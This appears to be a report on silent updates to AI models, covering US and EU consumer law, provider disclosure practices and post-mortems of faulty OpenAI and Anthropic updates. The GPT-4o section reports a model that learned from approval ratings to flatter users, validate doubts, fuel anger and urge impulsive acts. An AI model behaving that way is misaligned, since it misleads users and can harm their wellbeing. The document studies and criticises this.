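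A user who wanted to sue in the United States would first have to identify a promise the provider broke. Consumer terms rarely describe how a model will behave, and they usually warn that its answers may be wrong. California law implies a duty of good faith in every contract, which might restrain a provider that used its discretion to cheat people, but courts rarely use that duty to forbid something the contract expressly allows. The user would also need evidence of the change, which is harder to get where contracts restrict benchmarking.

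Providers can ask users to make a choice when they want to. In August 2025 Anthropic announced that it would train models on consumers' chats unless they opted out. It showed existing users a notice in the app, and after a deadline they had to choose before they could keep using Claude. The design had faults, including a switch preset to allow training, but Anthropic gave users a specific choice, which Tile did not do in its email. The choice was about the use of their data, and a changed model would not have triggered the same request under Anthropic's terms.

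### When a quiet change becomes deception

US consumer protection law can prohibit some conduct that contract law allows. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a ban on "unfair or deceptive" business practices. In February 2024, FTC staff warned companies against quietly rewriting their terms or privacy policies so they could train AI on existing customers' data. They cited a 2004 case against Gateway Learning, the company behind "Hooked on Phonics", which had begun sharing customers' data after changing its privacy policy without notifying them or getting their consent. A more recent case involved a genetic testing company that had retroactively widened the range of businesses it could share data with.

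The warning is still on the agency's website, although the FTC has new leadership and has removed other posts about AI from the same period. Common Dreams' *Trump FTC Deletes Lina Khan-Era Blog Posts* names some of the deleted articles, but not this one. The warning is a staff post, so it has no legal force. It relies on the principle that a company can't collect data under one promise and then use it under another. That principle is more durable than the post, since the Gateway case relied on it two decades earlier.

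Enforcement has narrowed in other respects. In July 2025 the White House told the FTC to review earlier AI investigations and orders that might burden innovation. The agency then set aside an order against Rytr, a writing service that people could use to produce fake reviews, because the company had not itself deceived anyone. It still pursues false claims about AI products. *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation* (DiResta, 2026) describes the agency's case against Workado, which allegedly misrepresented the accuracy of the AI-text detector it sold.

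Speaking for himself in March 2026, the director of the agency's consumer protection bureau argued in *Prepared Remarks for Venable Advertising Law Symposium* that a lack of transparency is a problem only when it misleads reasonable consumers about something that affects their choices (Mufarrige, 2026). Drivers need to know the full price of a car but not how its engine works. He considered privacy less important to many purchases than price or function. People choose a model for what it does, so by that reasoning a hidden change in its behaviour should often matter more than a hidden change in a privacy policy. They may well need to know that the model has become less reliable on questions about medicines, but not how the provider retrained it.

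In July, the FTC (2026) asked for comments on a proposed policy statement about companies that steer their systems' outputs towards undisclosed ideological objectives. This is the closest it has come to regulating model behaviour. According to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz (2026), the theory is that AI companies have marketed their products as tools that give the best answer they can, so secretly steering a model away from the correct answer may deceive users. A company could avoid deceiving users by disclosing the objective, but DiResta notes that the disclosure would have to be conspicuous enough to change what consumers expect, so a line in the terms of service would not be enough.

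Under this approach, a provider that quietly updated a chatbot to favour one party's account of an election could face a deception claim. The same is probably true of a provider that made its chatbot recommend the company's own products while presenting the advice as neutral. Wrong answers alone don't break the law, so if an update accidentally made the model worse at tax questions, the FTC would need something more, such as advertising that still promised the old accuracy. The proposal also targets state laws such as Colorado's AI Act, which the agency accuses of pressing companies to alter outputs for ideological reasons. People who disagree about politics are likely to disagree about which outputs a company has distorted.

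### Article 19 of the EU's Digital Content Directive

EU law deals directly with changes to the service. The Digital Content Directive of 2019, which member states have applied since January 2022, covers contracts under which a business supplies digital content or services to a consumer. It applies if the consumer pays money or provides personal data that the business uses for more than running the service and meeting its legal duties. A free chatbot can fall under the directive if its provider trains models on users' conversations.

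Under Article 19, a business that supplies a service over time must meet several conditions if it changes the service "beyond what is necessary" to keep it in line with the contract and with what consumers can reasonably expect. Repairs and security updates that only maintain that standard fall outside the article, and the directive requires the business to supply them.

The contract must allow the change and give a valid reason for it. The directive's preamble mentions adapting to a new technical environment, coping with more users and "other important operational reasons". A provider that reserved the right to change its model for any reason would not meet this condition. It's less clear how specific the reason must be. "To improve our services" could describe nearly every update, including some that make the service worse for the person paying for it.

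The change must not cost the consumer anything extra, so a provider can't use Article 19 to replace the model in a subscription and charge more for the new one.

The trader must also inform the consumer of the change clearly and comprehensibly, even if the change is small or welcome. Article 19 therefore leaves little room for silent updates that go beyond maintenance. But for a minor change, it doesn't require the trader to give notice in advance or in a particular form.

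If the change does more than minor harm to the consumer's access to the service or use of it, the business must also explain the change and its timing reasonably in advance, on a "durable medium" such as an email the consumer can keep. It must tell the consumer about the right to end the contract free of charge. The consumer has 30 days to do so from the notice or the change, whichever comes later, which allows people to try the new version before they decide. Someone who leaves gets back whatever they have paid for the remaining period.

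This right to terminate does not apply if the business lets the consumer keep the unmodified version at no extra cost and that version still meets the required standard. A provider could do this by leaving the old model in the menu, but that would not be enough if the old model had a serious security flaw.

Article 19 doesn't require consent. The provider may go ahead even if every user objects, and a user can only leave or accept an offer to keep the old version. The article is still an advance on US contract law, because it covers changes to the service itself, not only to the wording of the terms. Another EU directive, on unfair contract terms, makes the same distinction. Its list of suspect clauses has one entry for changing the terms without a valid reason given in the contract, and a separate one for changing the product's characteristics without a valid reason.

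### Article 19 applied to a shorter reasoning time

OpenAI cut GPT-5.2 Thinking's reasoning time three times in January 2026, twice deliberately and once by mistake. These cuts are a good test case. Suppose a teacher in Lyon pays for ChatGPT and uses the model to check solutions to physics problems.

The model could already answer acceptably, so the two deliberate changes probably went beyond maintenance and Article 19 would apply. OpenAI's reason for them, that users preferred faster replies, is a plausible operational one, but it is valid under the article only if the teacher's contract gives it. A court might accept a general reference in the contract to the ordinary development of the service, or might find it too vague. The subscription price stayed the same, so the second condition is met.

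OpenAI's case is weaker on whether the teacher was informed. If she could learn of the change only from a release log on the company's website, OpenAI would have to argue that publishing it there was enough to inform her, an argument similar to Talk America's in *Douglas*. A sentence next to the setting in the app would be much safer and would take her little time to read.

She would then have to show that the change did her more than minor harm. The preamble requires an objective assessment, based on the nature and purpose of the service and the features normal for services of its type. If the model began missing errors in one solution out of 50, she might consider this serious, but a court might consider it ordinary variation in a general chatbot. She would also need earlier results for comparison, either her own or someone else's. If she proved more than minor harm, OpenAI should have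 emailed her in advance, and she could leave within 30 days with a refund for the unused part of her subscription. She would lose the right to terminate if OpenAI gave her a button that restored the longer reasoning time at no extra cost, though she would probably prefer that to leaving.

Article 19 works best for changes a provider makes deliberately, so it fits the mistaken change badly. OpenAI had no reason for that change and could not have announced something it didn't know it was doing. The directive's general rules on faulty services are more helpful. If the shorter reasoning time brought the model below what consumers could reasonably expect, the teacher could demand that OpenAI fix it, and could claim a price reduction if it failed to. But with accidental changes, somebody first has to notice that the model has become worse.

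Value drift is harder still to assess, for example when an update makes a chatbot less willing to discuss religion, or noticeably colder. Users can still open it and type, so a provider could argue that the harm to "use" is minor. But a court could count the loss of warmth as serious in a companion app sold as warm and affectionate, since warmth is one of its main features. The objective test protects what people normally expect from a type of product, so it gives little protection to someone who relies on an unusual feature that the provider never advertised.

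### How many people read the terms

A right to object or leave is useful only to people who know that something has changed. For *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?* (2014), Yannis Bakos, Florencia Marotta-Wurgler and David Trossen tracked the browsing of 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 software companies. Only one or two in every thousand shoppers opened the licence agreement, and most of them read no more than a small part of it.

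The researchers were testing a well-known defence of standard contracts, which holds that a minority of careful readers protects everyone else because companies don't want to lose them. One or two readers in a thousand are too few to affect a company's sales much. The data came from people choosing what to buy, mostly before they had any relationship with the seller. Long-standing users of a chatbot might be more attentive, but they would have to be far more attentive for the defence to work.

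In an experiment for *The Biggest Lie on the Internet* (2020), Jonathan Obar and Anne Oeldorf-Hirsch asked 543 university students to sign up for a social network that, unknown to the students, didn't exist. About three-quarters chose a quick sign-up option that skipped the privacy policy. Those who opened the policy spent an average of 73 seconds on it, though it takes about half an hour to read. The average time spent on the terms of service, which take at least 15 minutes to read, was 51 seconds. Nearly everyone agreed to the terms, and 98% missed a clause requiring them to hand over their first-born child as payment.

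Students signing up for a research task had little at stake, and some may have assumed that no such clause could be enforceable. But Rainer Böhme and Stefan Köpsell found signs of the same habit among people using real software. In *Trained to Accept?* (2010), they showed 80,000 users of an online privacy tool different versions of a consent request. The more the request looked like a typical licence agreement, the more likely users were to agree. Böhme and Köpsell concluded that years of compulsory agreements had taught users to accept such requests without thinking.

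These results count against using a click on new terms as consent to a model update. The click may satisfy a court, as it would have in Tile's case, but it gives the provider almost no evidence of whether users understood or wanted the change. Asking every month would probably make the habit of clicking without reading worse. In medical ethics terms, the provider would have users' expressed agreement without the understanding that should accompany it.

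The experiments tested long documents that arrived just when people wanted to get on with something else, so they don't show that people ignore every question. In the Australian genetics project, most people answered optional questions that formed part of enrolment. A provider could describe a change in two sentences, beside a button that restores the old version. Users who cared could decide whether to switch back, and the rest could carry on. Experts can also read terms on other people's behalf, as the consumer association did when it sued Postbank. To assess a model update, though, they would need test results from both versions more than the text of the terms.

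### The case for flexible terms

Providers have good reasons to want terms that let them change the service freely. Millions of people share one system, and a company can't negotiate with each of them. If a contract guaranteed one fixed version for a year, the provider would have to keep running it even if nearly everyone had switched to a newer one, and all subscribers would pay for that. Detailed promises about a model's behaviour would also be risky. A model can answer the same question differently twice, so a provider that guaranteed a certain tone or accuracy might break its contract without changing anything.

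Flexible terms also let a provider make security fixes and rollbacks immediately. Detailed advance notice of a security fix could help attackers find the hole. Many other changes are improvements, which customers on a flexible contract receive without paying more or signing anything. Mufarrige's point that more consumer information doesn't always lead to better decisions also applies here.

These are strong arguments against asking for individual consent to every update, but much weaker arguments for updating without telling users. A company that can send new software to millions of people overnight can also show them a sentence about it, or do so afterwards in an emergency. The need for fast fixes also doesn't explain why someone who paid for a year in advance should lose the rest of the money when the service becomes substantially worse in the second month. Article 19 allows nearly everything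 that providers reasonably want. They can make repairs at once and improvements with short notice, and they owe a refund only to people who suffer more than minor harm and decide to leave.

The right to leave works well for someone who wants a refund and has another chatbot in mind. The directive also gives departing consumers a right to retrieve much of the content they created, though they can't take the old model's behaviour with them. The right to leave does less for organisations that build products on a model, because Article 19 covers only consumers. A large bank may be able to negotiate six months' notice before the provider withdraws a snapshot, while a small software firm usually has to accept the standard terms.

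## What model providers disclose about updates

People can use a right to leave after an update, or to keep the old version, only if they know that something has changed. In mid-2023, developers suspected that OpenAI's models had been getting worse for weeks. Logan Kilpatrick of OpenAI replied that the company didn't change the models in its API without telling customers. Willison (2023), a programmer and blogger, pointed out that this reply didn't cover ChatGPT, which he suspected OpenAI updated far more often. Providers now publish long safety reports and dated release notes, but chatbot users still learn less than developers do, and neither group can check most of what providers tell them.

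### How the Silent Updates Scorecard works

The scorecard that Abraham and Bucknall published in August 2026 covers nine companies that serve their own models: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21. Its 29 questions concern what an outsider can learn from public documents, terms of service and ordinary API access. They include whether customers can pin a version and how many days' notice the provider gives before retiring a model. Four further questions apply to seven hosts, such as AWS Bedrock and Together AI, which run other companies' models on their own machines.

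One person did all the scoring. A co-author then checked whether the more than 270 entries of evidence supported each score, but did not rescore the providers. Where every provider scored zero on a question, the researchers also searched for counterexamples, so their findings that no provider does something are among the better tested.

The nine providers averaged 16.4 points out of 37, or 44.4%. OpenAI scored highest with 23. Meta scored lowest with 8, partly because it restricted access to its API during the study. The total combines very different things, such as how long a company supports its models and whether it describes changes in their behaviour, so the answers to single questions are more informative than the ranking. A low score shows only that outsiders couldn't find the information, not that a company neglected its own tests or deceived anyone.

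A broader annual survey, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), also found that companies reveal little about what happens after release. Their average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. But the 2025 edition added questions and companies, so the fall doesn't prove that any particular company became more secretive.

### One name for ten models

All nine providers on the scorecard show version identifiers in their APIs, and five document a way to pin a snapshot. Only two publish a list of the snapshots their aliases currently point to.

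DeepSeek's alias deepseek-chat shows why such a list matters. DeepSeek's *Change Log* records ten releases under that name, from V2-0517 in May 2024 to V3.2 in December 2025. A program written to use the alias in late May 2024 and never changed would have run on all ten. In April 2026 DeepSeek pointed the name to another model, V4-Flash, and announced that it would discontinue the name in July.

DeepSeek disclosed all ten releases, but its log entries mostly list improvements. In May 2024 the model's accuracy on an instruction-following test rose from 63.9% to 77.6%. The next version was much better at role play, and one in September 2025 mixed Chinese and English less often. None of the ten entries lists a task at which the new version was worse. A company with a customer service bot could learn from the log that the bot's model had improved at mathematics, but not whether it would now refuse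 different requests.

Some of DeepSeek's later entries are more precise. In July 2026 the company said it had changed only V4-Flash's post-training, the later stage of training that shapes how a model responds. It also said its chatbot and the V4-Pro model in its API had not changed, which spared users of those products unnecessary testing.

### What release notes leave out

Eight of the nine providers keep a changelog. Fewer than half document changes in how existing versions behave (the paper gives the number as four in one place and three in another). Only two point out changes that matter for safety, such as changes in what a model refuses to do. Only two offer the log in a form that software can read, so most deployers need someone to check a web page regularly.

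Abraham and Bucknall found that providers document launches and prices more consistently than behaviour, and notes from late 2026 fit that pattern. The entry for Claude Fable 5.2 in Anthropic's *Release notes* lists a new price of $8 per million units of input text, instead of $10, and links to guides for developers who want to switch. OpenAI's 7 October entry about pointing its chat-latest alias to a different model doesn't name a dated snapshot or describe any difference in behaviour.

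Whether that update was silent depends on which of Abraham and Bucknall's definitions one uses. Under their general definition, an update is not silent if the provider discloses it publicly, as OpenAI did. The definition they use for scoring also requires the provider to link the change to a specific version and date. This stricter definition is more useful for consent, because anyone who wants to judge an update needs to know which model to test.

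OpenAI's note on the image bug it fixed in September 2026 was much more helpful because it named the affected models and tasks, and a developer could act on it within minutes.

A change in a model's values is harder to describe than a bug. On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced revisions to its Model Spec, the document that sets out how it wants its models to behave. The revisions covered appropriate relationships with teenagers and questions based on false premises, among other things. The document shows what the company intends, which helps people tell deliberate value drift from an accident. But the announcement doesn't identify which models follow the new text or report whether their answers have changed. The scorecard also found that none of the nine providers links its usage policies to a particular version of a model.

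### Notice before a model disappears

Providers are more specific about retiring models. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models and three for specialised variants, while previews may get as little as two weeks. It can give less notice for safety or legal reasons. It emails customers who use the model and advises them to run representative requests on both the old model and its replacement.

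The dates on OpenAI's list don't always match this policy. The company announced on 11 June 2026 that it would shut down the original GPT-5 snapshot on 11 December, six months later. For GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which do not look like specialised variants, the list shows only three months' notice, from 14 October to 14 January, without explanation. A business that had planned for six months would have only half that time to test a replacement.

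Anthropic keeps the weights of a pinned model fixed. It tells customers who notice different behaviour that the most likely cause is an update to the surrounding infrastructure. This is honest, but it leaves customers to infer updates from changes in the model's behaviour.

Google openly offers aliases that change. Google Cloud's *Model versions* says these aliases always point to the latest stable model and lists which model that is. But Google also redirects names that customers might take for fixed versions. In February 2026, it gave eleven days' notice that it would shut down gemini-3-pro-preview, then pointed the name to the next preview model. In October, it announced the deprecation of gemini-3.7-flash and the redirect to its successor in a single entry.

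When OpenAI shuts down a model, requests for it fail, so the customer can't overlook the change, but its product may stop working. Google's redirect to a different model keeps the product running, but a customer who doesn't read the release notes may never find out. A redirect is probably the better choice for a shop's chatbot. For software that screens job applicants, a failed request would be safer, since the employer would otherwise assess people with a model it had never tested.

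### Chatbots and hosted copies

Seven of the scorecard's providers run both a chatbot and an API, and none disclosed which dated snapshot its chatbot used. DeepSeek has since done so, announcing on 17 October 2026 that its website and app had moved to DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash-1017. The announcement shows that a provider can disclose the snapshot in one sentence.

OpenAI still tends to use the names of model families in ChatGPT. In October 2026, OpenAI told paying users in its *ChatGPT release notes* that one default setting might now give them GPT-6.1 Terra instead of GPT-6.1 Sol. One of these names can also cover two versions at once. 9to5Mac reported that OpenAI had revised GPT-5.6 Sol for ordinary ChatGPT conversations but left the version in ChatGPT Work and the coding tool Codex unchanged. OpenAI disclosed this difference, but someone who later read a test of "GPT-5.6 Sol" might not know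 which version the tester used.

Hosts can add further differences. By default, Microsoft's Azure service applies a content filter that OpenAI's own API doesn't have. Hosts can also quantize a model, which means storing its weights with less numerical precision. This saves computing power but may alter some answers. Of the seven hosts, only Together AI discloses the precision of each model.

A host may also keep offering a model after its maker has retired it. Anthropic removed Claude 3 Haiku from its own API in April 2026, while AWS Bedrock planned to offer it for another 143 days. A company that wanted to keep the old version could therefore have moved to Bedrock for that period, but only because the two retirement dates happened to differ.

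### Linking the tested model to the one people use

Disclosure is most useful when it includes test results. Seven of the nine providers publish quantitative safety results, and six compare the safety of successive versions. These figures help users only if the provider tested the same model that users get. Abraham and Bucknall call the link between the tested model and the deployed one the *chain of custody*, a term from criminal law for the record showing that an exhibit in court is the object the police collected.

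The researchers checked whether each provider's most recent safety report named a unique model version that customers could still call, and whether it described the tests in enough detail for an outsider to repeat them. No provider's report met all three conditions.

OpenAI's forty-page safety report on GPT-5 gives separate results for several kinds of harmful request. The report calls the tested models gpt-5-thinking and gpt-5-main, but developers use snapshots with names such as gpt-5-2025-08-07. The report doesn't match the two sets of names, so an outsider can't tell which snapshot produced the results.

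Anthropic came closest to reporting results for the model it released. According to its report on Claude Opus 4.7, the company ran its evaluations on the final released snapshot. But for some dangerous capabilities, it gives the highest score from several internal snapshots, including some without safeguards. This is a sensible way to estimate the worst case, but that score doesn't measure the product customers use.

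Even if a report gave exact version names, outsiders would have to take the provider's word for which version is running. An API reply can include a version name, but the provider supplies it. No provider offers a public way to confirm that the weights, system prompt and filters in use are the ones it tested. The FDA's change plans avoid much of this problem because the agency knows which version it authorised.

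The host Replicate labels each deployed version with a content hash, a short code calculated from the version's files. If a single bit of the files changes, the code changes. Replicate also keeps older versions available under their codes. A customer still has to trust the host to report the code correctly, but an auditor with access to the files could check it. A provider of closed models could publish codes for its weights, prompt and filters without publishing their contents.

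### Contracts that may deter outside tests

Independent researchers could find some undisclosed changes by comparing a model's answers over time, but six of the nine providers have terms that may discourage them. Cohere explicitly forbids using its service for "benchmarking or competitive purposes". OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI have broader clauses about competing products that could extend to benchmarking. Cohere has the second-highest total on the scorecard, so a company can publish a lot about its models and still restrict outside tests.

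Abraham and Bucknall point out that the risk is real, because Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude under such a clause in July 2025. Press reports named benchmarking among the reasons. But OpenAI is a direct competitor, so the case is weak evidence of how Anthropic would treat a university. Researchers have published many tests of commercial models, including the election study that detected GPT-4o's abrupt change in 2024. The clauses may still discourage a small team that can't afford a legal dispute or manage without its account.

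The researchers propose a *safe harbour*, a rule that would protect people who test models in good faith for auditing, governance or academic research. To qualify, testers might have to publish their methods, have no commercial purpose and notify the provider. These conditions would suit a university but could exclude a business that tests an update to protect its own customers. Such a business would need a separate right to compare versions, a practice OpenAI's migration advice already encourages.

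### Three triggers for disclosure

Laws often impose duties when a change is "material" or "substantial" without defining how large the change must be. The European Commission's threshold is based on computing power, so it does not cover changes to prompts and filters. Abraham and Bucknall propose three triggers instead, each with its own duty.

| Trigger | What sets it off | What the provider must do |
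|---|---|---|
| Capability | A large shift on a set of benchmarks, a significant change in refusals on fixed safety questions, or a new dangerous ability | Repeat the full safety evaluation and possibly have the model's legal status reconsidered |
| Drift | Answers to a large fixed set of prompts move beyond a set limit | Update the model's documentation |
| Component | A change to the system prompt, filters, retrieval, routing, tools or reasoning time, among others | Log and disclose the change within a fixed period |

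The triggers complement one another. When Anthropic told Claude Code to keep its replies short, the company believed its tests had found no harm, so a capability trigger might not have applied. The component trigger would have applied anyway, and users who noticed worse answers would have had a likely explanation. No log would have included OpenAI's accidental cut to GPT-5.2 Thinking's reasoning time, but a regular drift test might have revealed it.

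The numerical limits in the paper are only illustrations, and the researchers don't try to settle which behaviours matter. For example, if the fixed prompts contain coding and medical questions but no personal conversations, a companion app could become much colder without setting off the drift trigger.

Abraham and Bucknall also warn of Goodhart's law, under which a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to aim for it. A provider that knows the test prompts could keep the model's answers to them stable while its other behavior changes. Regulators could reduce this problem, though not remove it, by rotating the prompts or letting qualified outsiders use secret ones.

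### The providers' objections

Providers have a good security reason to keep some details private. If a company published the exact rules of a new filter, attackers could look for requests that the rules don't cover.

A company can disclose that a filter has changed without explaining how to evade it. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it told developers that a monitor would check the model's work as an agent for signs of misalignment and might stop a conversation for review. The notice didn't reveal what the monitor looks for. A similar notice about an updated filter could give the date and general purpose of the change and the kinds of harmless requests the filter might now block.

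Providers can also object that most small changes don't matter to anyone. Ferrario and Hatherley agree in *Update Opacity* (2026) that announcing every change would overload users, but argue that announcing none would leave users relying on a system that no longer behaves as they expect. They use "update opacity" to mean that even expert users can't explain why a new version gives a different answer to the same input.

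More documents don't necessarily solve this. The developer may have kept no useful record, or users may be unable to access it. Even users who have the document may be unable to use it. For example, a doctor in an emergency may have no time to read technical notes, and a loan officer would gain nothing from hearing that last night's retraining had shifted a model's weights.

Ferrario and Hatherley suggest that developers regularly measure several qualities of a system, such as accuracy and the effectiveness of human oversight, and use the results to assign it to one of a few levels. If it drops to a lower level, someone must decide whether it needs a new assessment or a rollback. Smaller changes don't require that decision, but users should hear about them once they pass a threshold that matters for the users' work. For example, if accuracy were the only measure and the top level began at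 90%, a medical system that fell from 97% to 91% would stay in that level, but a doctor who had learned to trust almost every warning would still need to know about the drop.

Ferrario and Hatherley acknowledge that there is no single correct set of measurements or thresholds, and a consumer chatbot has too many uses for one accuracy figure to describe its performance. But their approach fits well with the component trigger if providers disclose updates in two ways. They could list every change in a public log for deployers, researchers and works councils, and send ordinary users a short message only when an update is likely to affect them.

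Cost is a weaker objection. Abraham and Bucknall expect companies to resist the triggers because they would mean more compliance work, more exposure to audits and less freedom to make changes. Running a large set of tests after every edit could be expensive for a small provider, but recording the date and purpose of a change costs very little, and a company that can roll back a change presumably keeps such a record already.

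### Why disclosure is not consent

Medical ethics treats disclosure as only one condition of valid consent. Without it, neither the people affected by an update nor their representatives can agree to it or refuse it. A works council that doesn't know a provider has replaced a model can't ask the employer to compare the two versions. If the provider's report describes a different version from the one in use, the council may agree to a model it will never receive.

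People can understand an accurate notice about an update and still have no way to refuse the update. In October 2026, Google's customers could read that their requests now went to another model, but the note offered no option to stay with the old one. Disclosure mainly helps people who already have some other power. For example, a deployer can delay its own switch while it tests the new version, and a consumer in the EU may be able to leave with a refund.

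Advance disclosure can also give users time to object. DeepSeek had planned to stop offering V4 Pro through its API on 14 September 2026, but four days before that date it announced that it would continue because of user demand. The company still made the decision itself and left open the possibility of changing it later.

A provider can sometimes easily offer a real choice about a small technical change. On 30 October 2026, OpenAI changed how its service for building agents condenses long conversations. The service now does this in the background by default, but the changelog lists a setting that restores the earlier method. A developer who reads the entry can refuse the change without leaving the service or affecting anyone else.

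A changelog doesn't let a job applicant accept or refuse an update to the model an employer uses to assess them. Even if the provider describes the update perfectly, the description goes to the employer, who may not read it or pass it on.

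## Two faulty updates that reached users: OpenAI in April 2025 and Anthropic in August 2025

A provider can disclose only what it knows about an update. In April 2025 OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that flattered its users, and in August Anthropic introduced three bugs that made some Claude models give worse answers. Neither company's checks stopped these faults before they reached users. Both companies later published post-mortems explaining what had gone wrong and why.

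### How GPT-4o learned to flatter

In its first year in ChatGPT, GPT-4o received five major updates to its personality and helpfulness. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), each involved new post-training. In post-training, the model first learns from examples of ideal answers. It then answers many prompts, and *reward signals* score the answers for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like them. Training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely, so the weight of each signal shapes how the model behaves.

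The April update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One added a reward signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. A thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but the signal also rewarded agreement, because users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them.

Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. The company's early assessment was that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting *sycophancy*, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. ChatGPT's memory of a user sometimes made the sycophancy worse, though OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly.

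Besides flattering users, the updated model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. OpenAI acknowledged that this could endanger users' mental health or make them emotionally over-reliant on the chatbot.

### Why OpenAI released it

The update generally did well in OpenAI's offline evaluations, which run the model on fixed sets of questions about mathematics, coding and everyday conversation. It also did well in an A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new version while the company tracked their ratings and usage. The safety evaluations could block a release, but they mostly tested for harm by malicious users and for bad answers on high-stakes topics such as suicide. No release check measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had discussed the risk of it in GPT-4o for some time.

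OpenAI also has experienced staff talk to each new model before launch. Some of them reported that this one "felt" slightly off, but their concerns were mostly about its tone and style, and they didn't name sycophancy as the problem. The company had to decide whether to hold back an update with good results because of a few people's impressions. It released the update because the users who had tried it liked it, and later called this the wrong decision.

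The A/B test was weaker evidence than it must have seemed, because OpenAI had trained the model on thumbs-up ratings and then judged it by the same kind of rating. A model that has learned to win approval will do well on such a test whether or not its advice has improved.

### The rollback

The update began reaching users on Thursday 24 April and had reached everyone by Friday. OpenAI watched early usage and feedback for two days, and by Sunday it was clear something was wrong. Late that night the company changed the system prompt to reduce the worst effects. On Monday it began returning users to the previous version. This took about 24 hours because the company wanted to avoid causing new faults. MacRumors' *ChatGPT's Excessive Flattery Prompts OpenAI to Roll Back Update* (2025) reported that free users got the old version back first, while paying subscribers were still waiting on Tuesday.

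OpenAI had not announced the update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle, and it admitted that its release notes had contained too little information. It promised to treat problems with a model's personality, reliability or honesty as reasons to block a launch, even when the measurements looked good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, let volunteers try new versions first in some cases, and announce even subtle updates to ChatGPT's models and explain their known limitations.

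In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI conceded that a single default personality could not suit all of the roughly 500 million people who were using ChatGPT every week.

### Three bugs in the software that runs Claude

Anthropic's bugs were in the serving software, so its models' weights didn't change. The company runs Claude on chips made by Amazon, Nvidia and Google, and wants users to get equally good answers from each. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) explains how the company failed to achieve this for about six weeks.

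The first bug sent requests to the wrong servers. From 5 August, about 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers that Anthropic had set up for an upcoming feature, which would let the model read up to a million tokens (words or pieces of words) at once. Those servers gave worse answers to ordinary short requests. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers sent many more requests to the wrong ones. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the bug affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests.

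The share of requests understates how many people noticed. Once one of these servers had answered a user, it would probably answer that user's follow-up questions too. Anthropic found that about 30% of people who used Claude Code during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server.

The second bug began on 25 August, when Anthropic deployed a faulty configuration to its servers that use Google's chips, called TPUs. It occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear. A user who asked a question in English might find a Thai word in the middle of the answer, and a programmer might find an obvious syntax error in the code.

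The third bug affected how Claude picks each next token. The model calculates a probability for every possible token, discards the least likely ones and draws at random from the rest. On TPUs, some steps of this calculation used 16-bit numbers and others 32-bit numbers, so two steps could give different tokens the highest probability. Sometimes the model then left the most likely token out of the draw.

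Anthropic had noticed dropped tokens in December 2024 and added a workaround. On 26 August 2025 it released code meant to fix the cause and removed the workaround. But the workaround had also been hiding a different error. To save time, the TPU software used an approximate method to find the most likely tokens, and for certain combinations of settings this method returned completely wrong results. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time, and the error could appear or disappear when engineers turned on debugging tools.

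The bug reached users through an attempt to make the model more accurate. Anthropic eventually replaced the approximate method with an exact one and accepted a small loss of efficiency.

### From complaints to causes

Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic couldn't easily distinguish their reports from normal variation in feedback. When the company first confirmed a fault, Willison (2025) remarked in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality* that such complaints often turn out to be unfounded. Anthropic said in its notice that a rollout of its serving software had degraded some Opus 4.1 answers for 56.5 hours. By then, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*, developers were widely sharing examples of bad answers, and some suspected Anthropic of deliberately limiting quality to save computing power, which the company denied.

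Anthropic's evaluations didn't show the decline that users described, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake and could still reach the right answer. The three bugs also produced different symptoms on different platforms, which made the reports seem to contradict each other. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's change to the traffic.

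Privacy rules also slowed the search. Engineers had only limited access to conversations that users had not submitted as feedback, so they often couldn't examine the faulty answers, which made users' reports especially valuable. After Anthropic found the token-picking bug in Claude Haiku 3.5 and reversed the change there, it noticed that complaints about Claude Opus 3 fitted the same pattern and reversed the change for that model too. In its incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic credits detailed reports from the community with helping to identify the bugs.

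Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations, continuous quality checks on the systems serving users, and better tools for investigating complaints. The software developer Mike Hearn thought this missed the point. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes him on the apparent absence of unit tests, which check small pieces of code separately. His criticism is persuasive for the third bug, because testing the token-picking step alone can reveal an error that isn't visible in a finished answer. But the error appeared only under certain conditions, so a simple unit test could have missed it too.

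### Claude Code in spring 2026

Anthropic published a similar post-mortem in April 2026, after weeks of complaints about Claude Code. It traced the complaints to three changes: the lower default reasoning effort, the instruction to keep replies short, and a memory bug.

Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation so the model can see why it made each edit. On 26 March, Anthropic began deleting old reasoning when a user returned after more than an hour, to make resuming faster and cheaper. Because of a bug, the program then kept deleting reasoning at every turn. Claude kept working with less and less record of its reasons, and users saw it repeat itself and make odd choices. The bug probably also made them reach their usage limits sooner.

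The change had passed human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated tests, and use by Anthropic's own staff. Two unrelated experiments made the bug hard to reproduce inside the company, and engineers took more than a week to find the cause. They later had two Claude models review the faulty code. Opus 4.7 found the bug when it had enough surrounding code, while Opus 4.6 did not.

Users couldn't easily work out the cause either. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026), their symptoms depended on when they used the program and which features they relied on. Fortune (2026) reported that some power users had cancelled their subscriptions, and that some felt "gaslit" by the company's response. Cybersecurity professionals also warned that the lower-quality code could be dangerous. That danger extends to people who have never used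 Claude Code but rely on software written with it.

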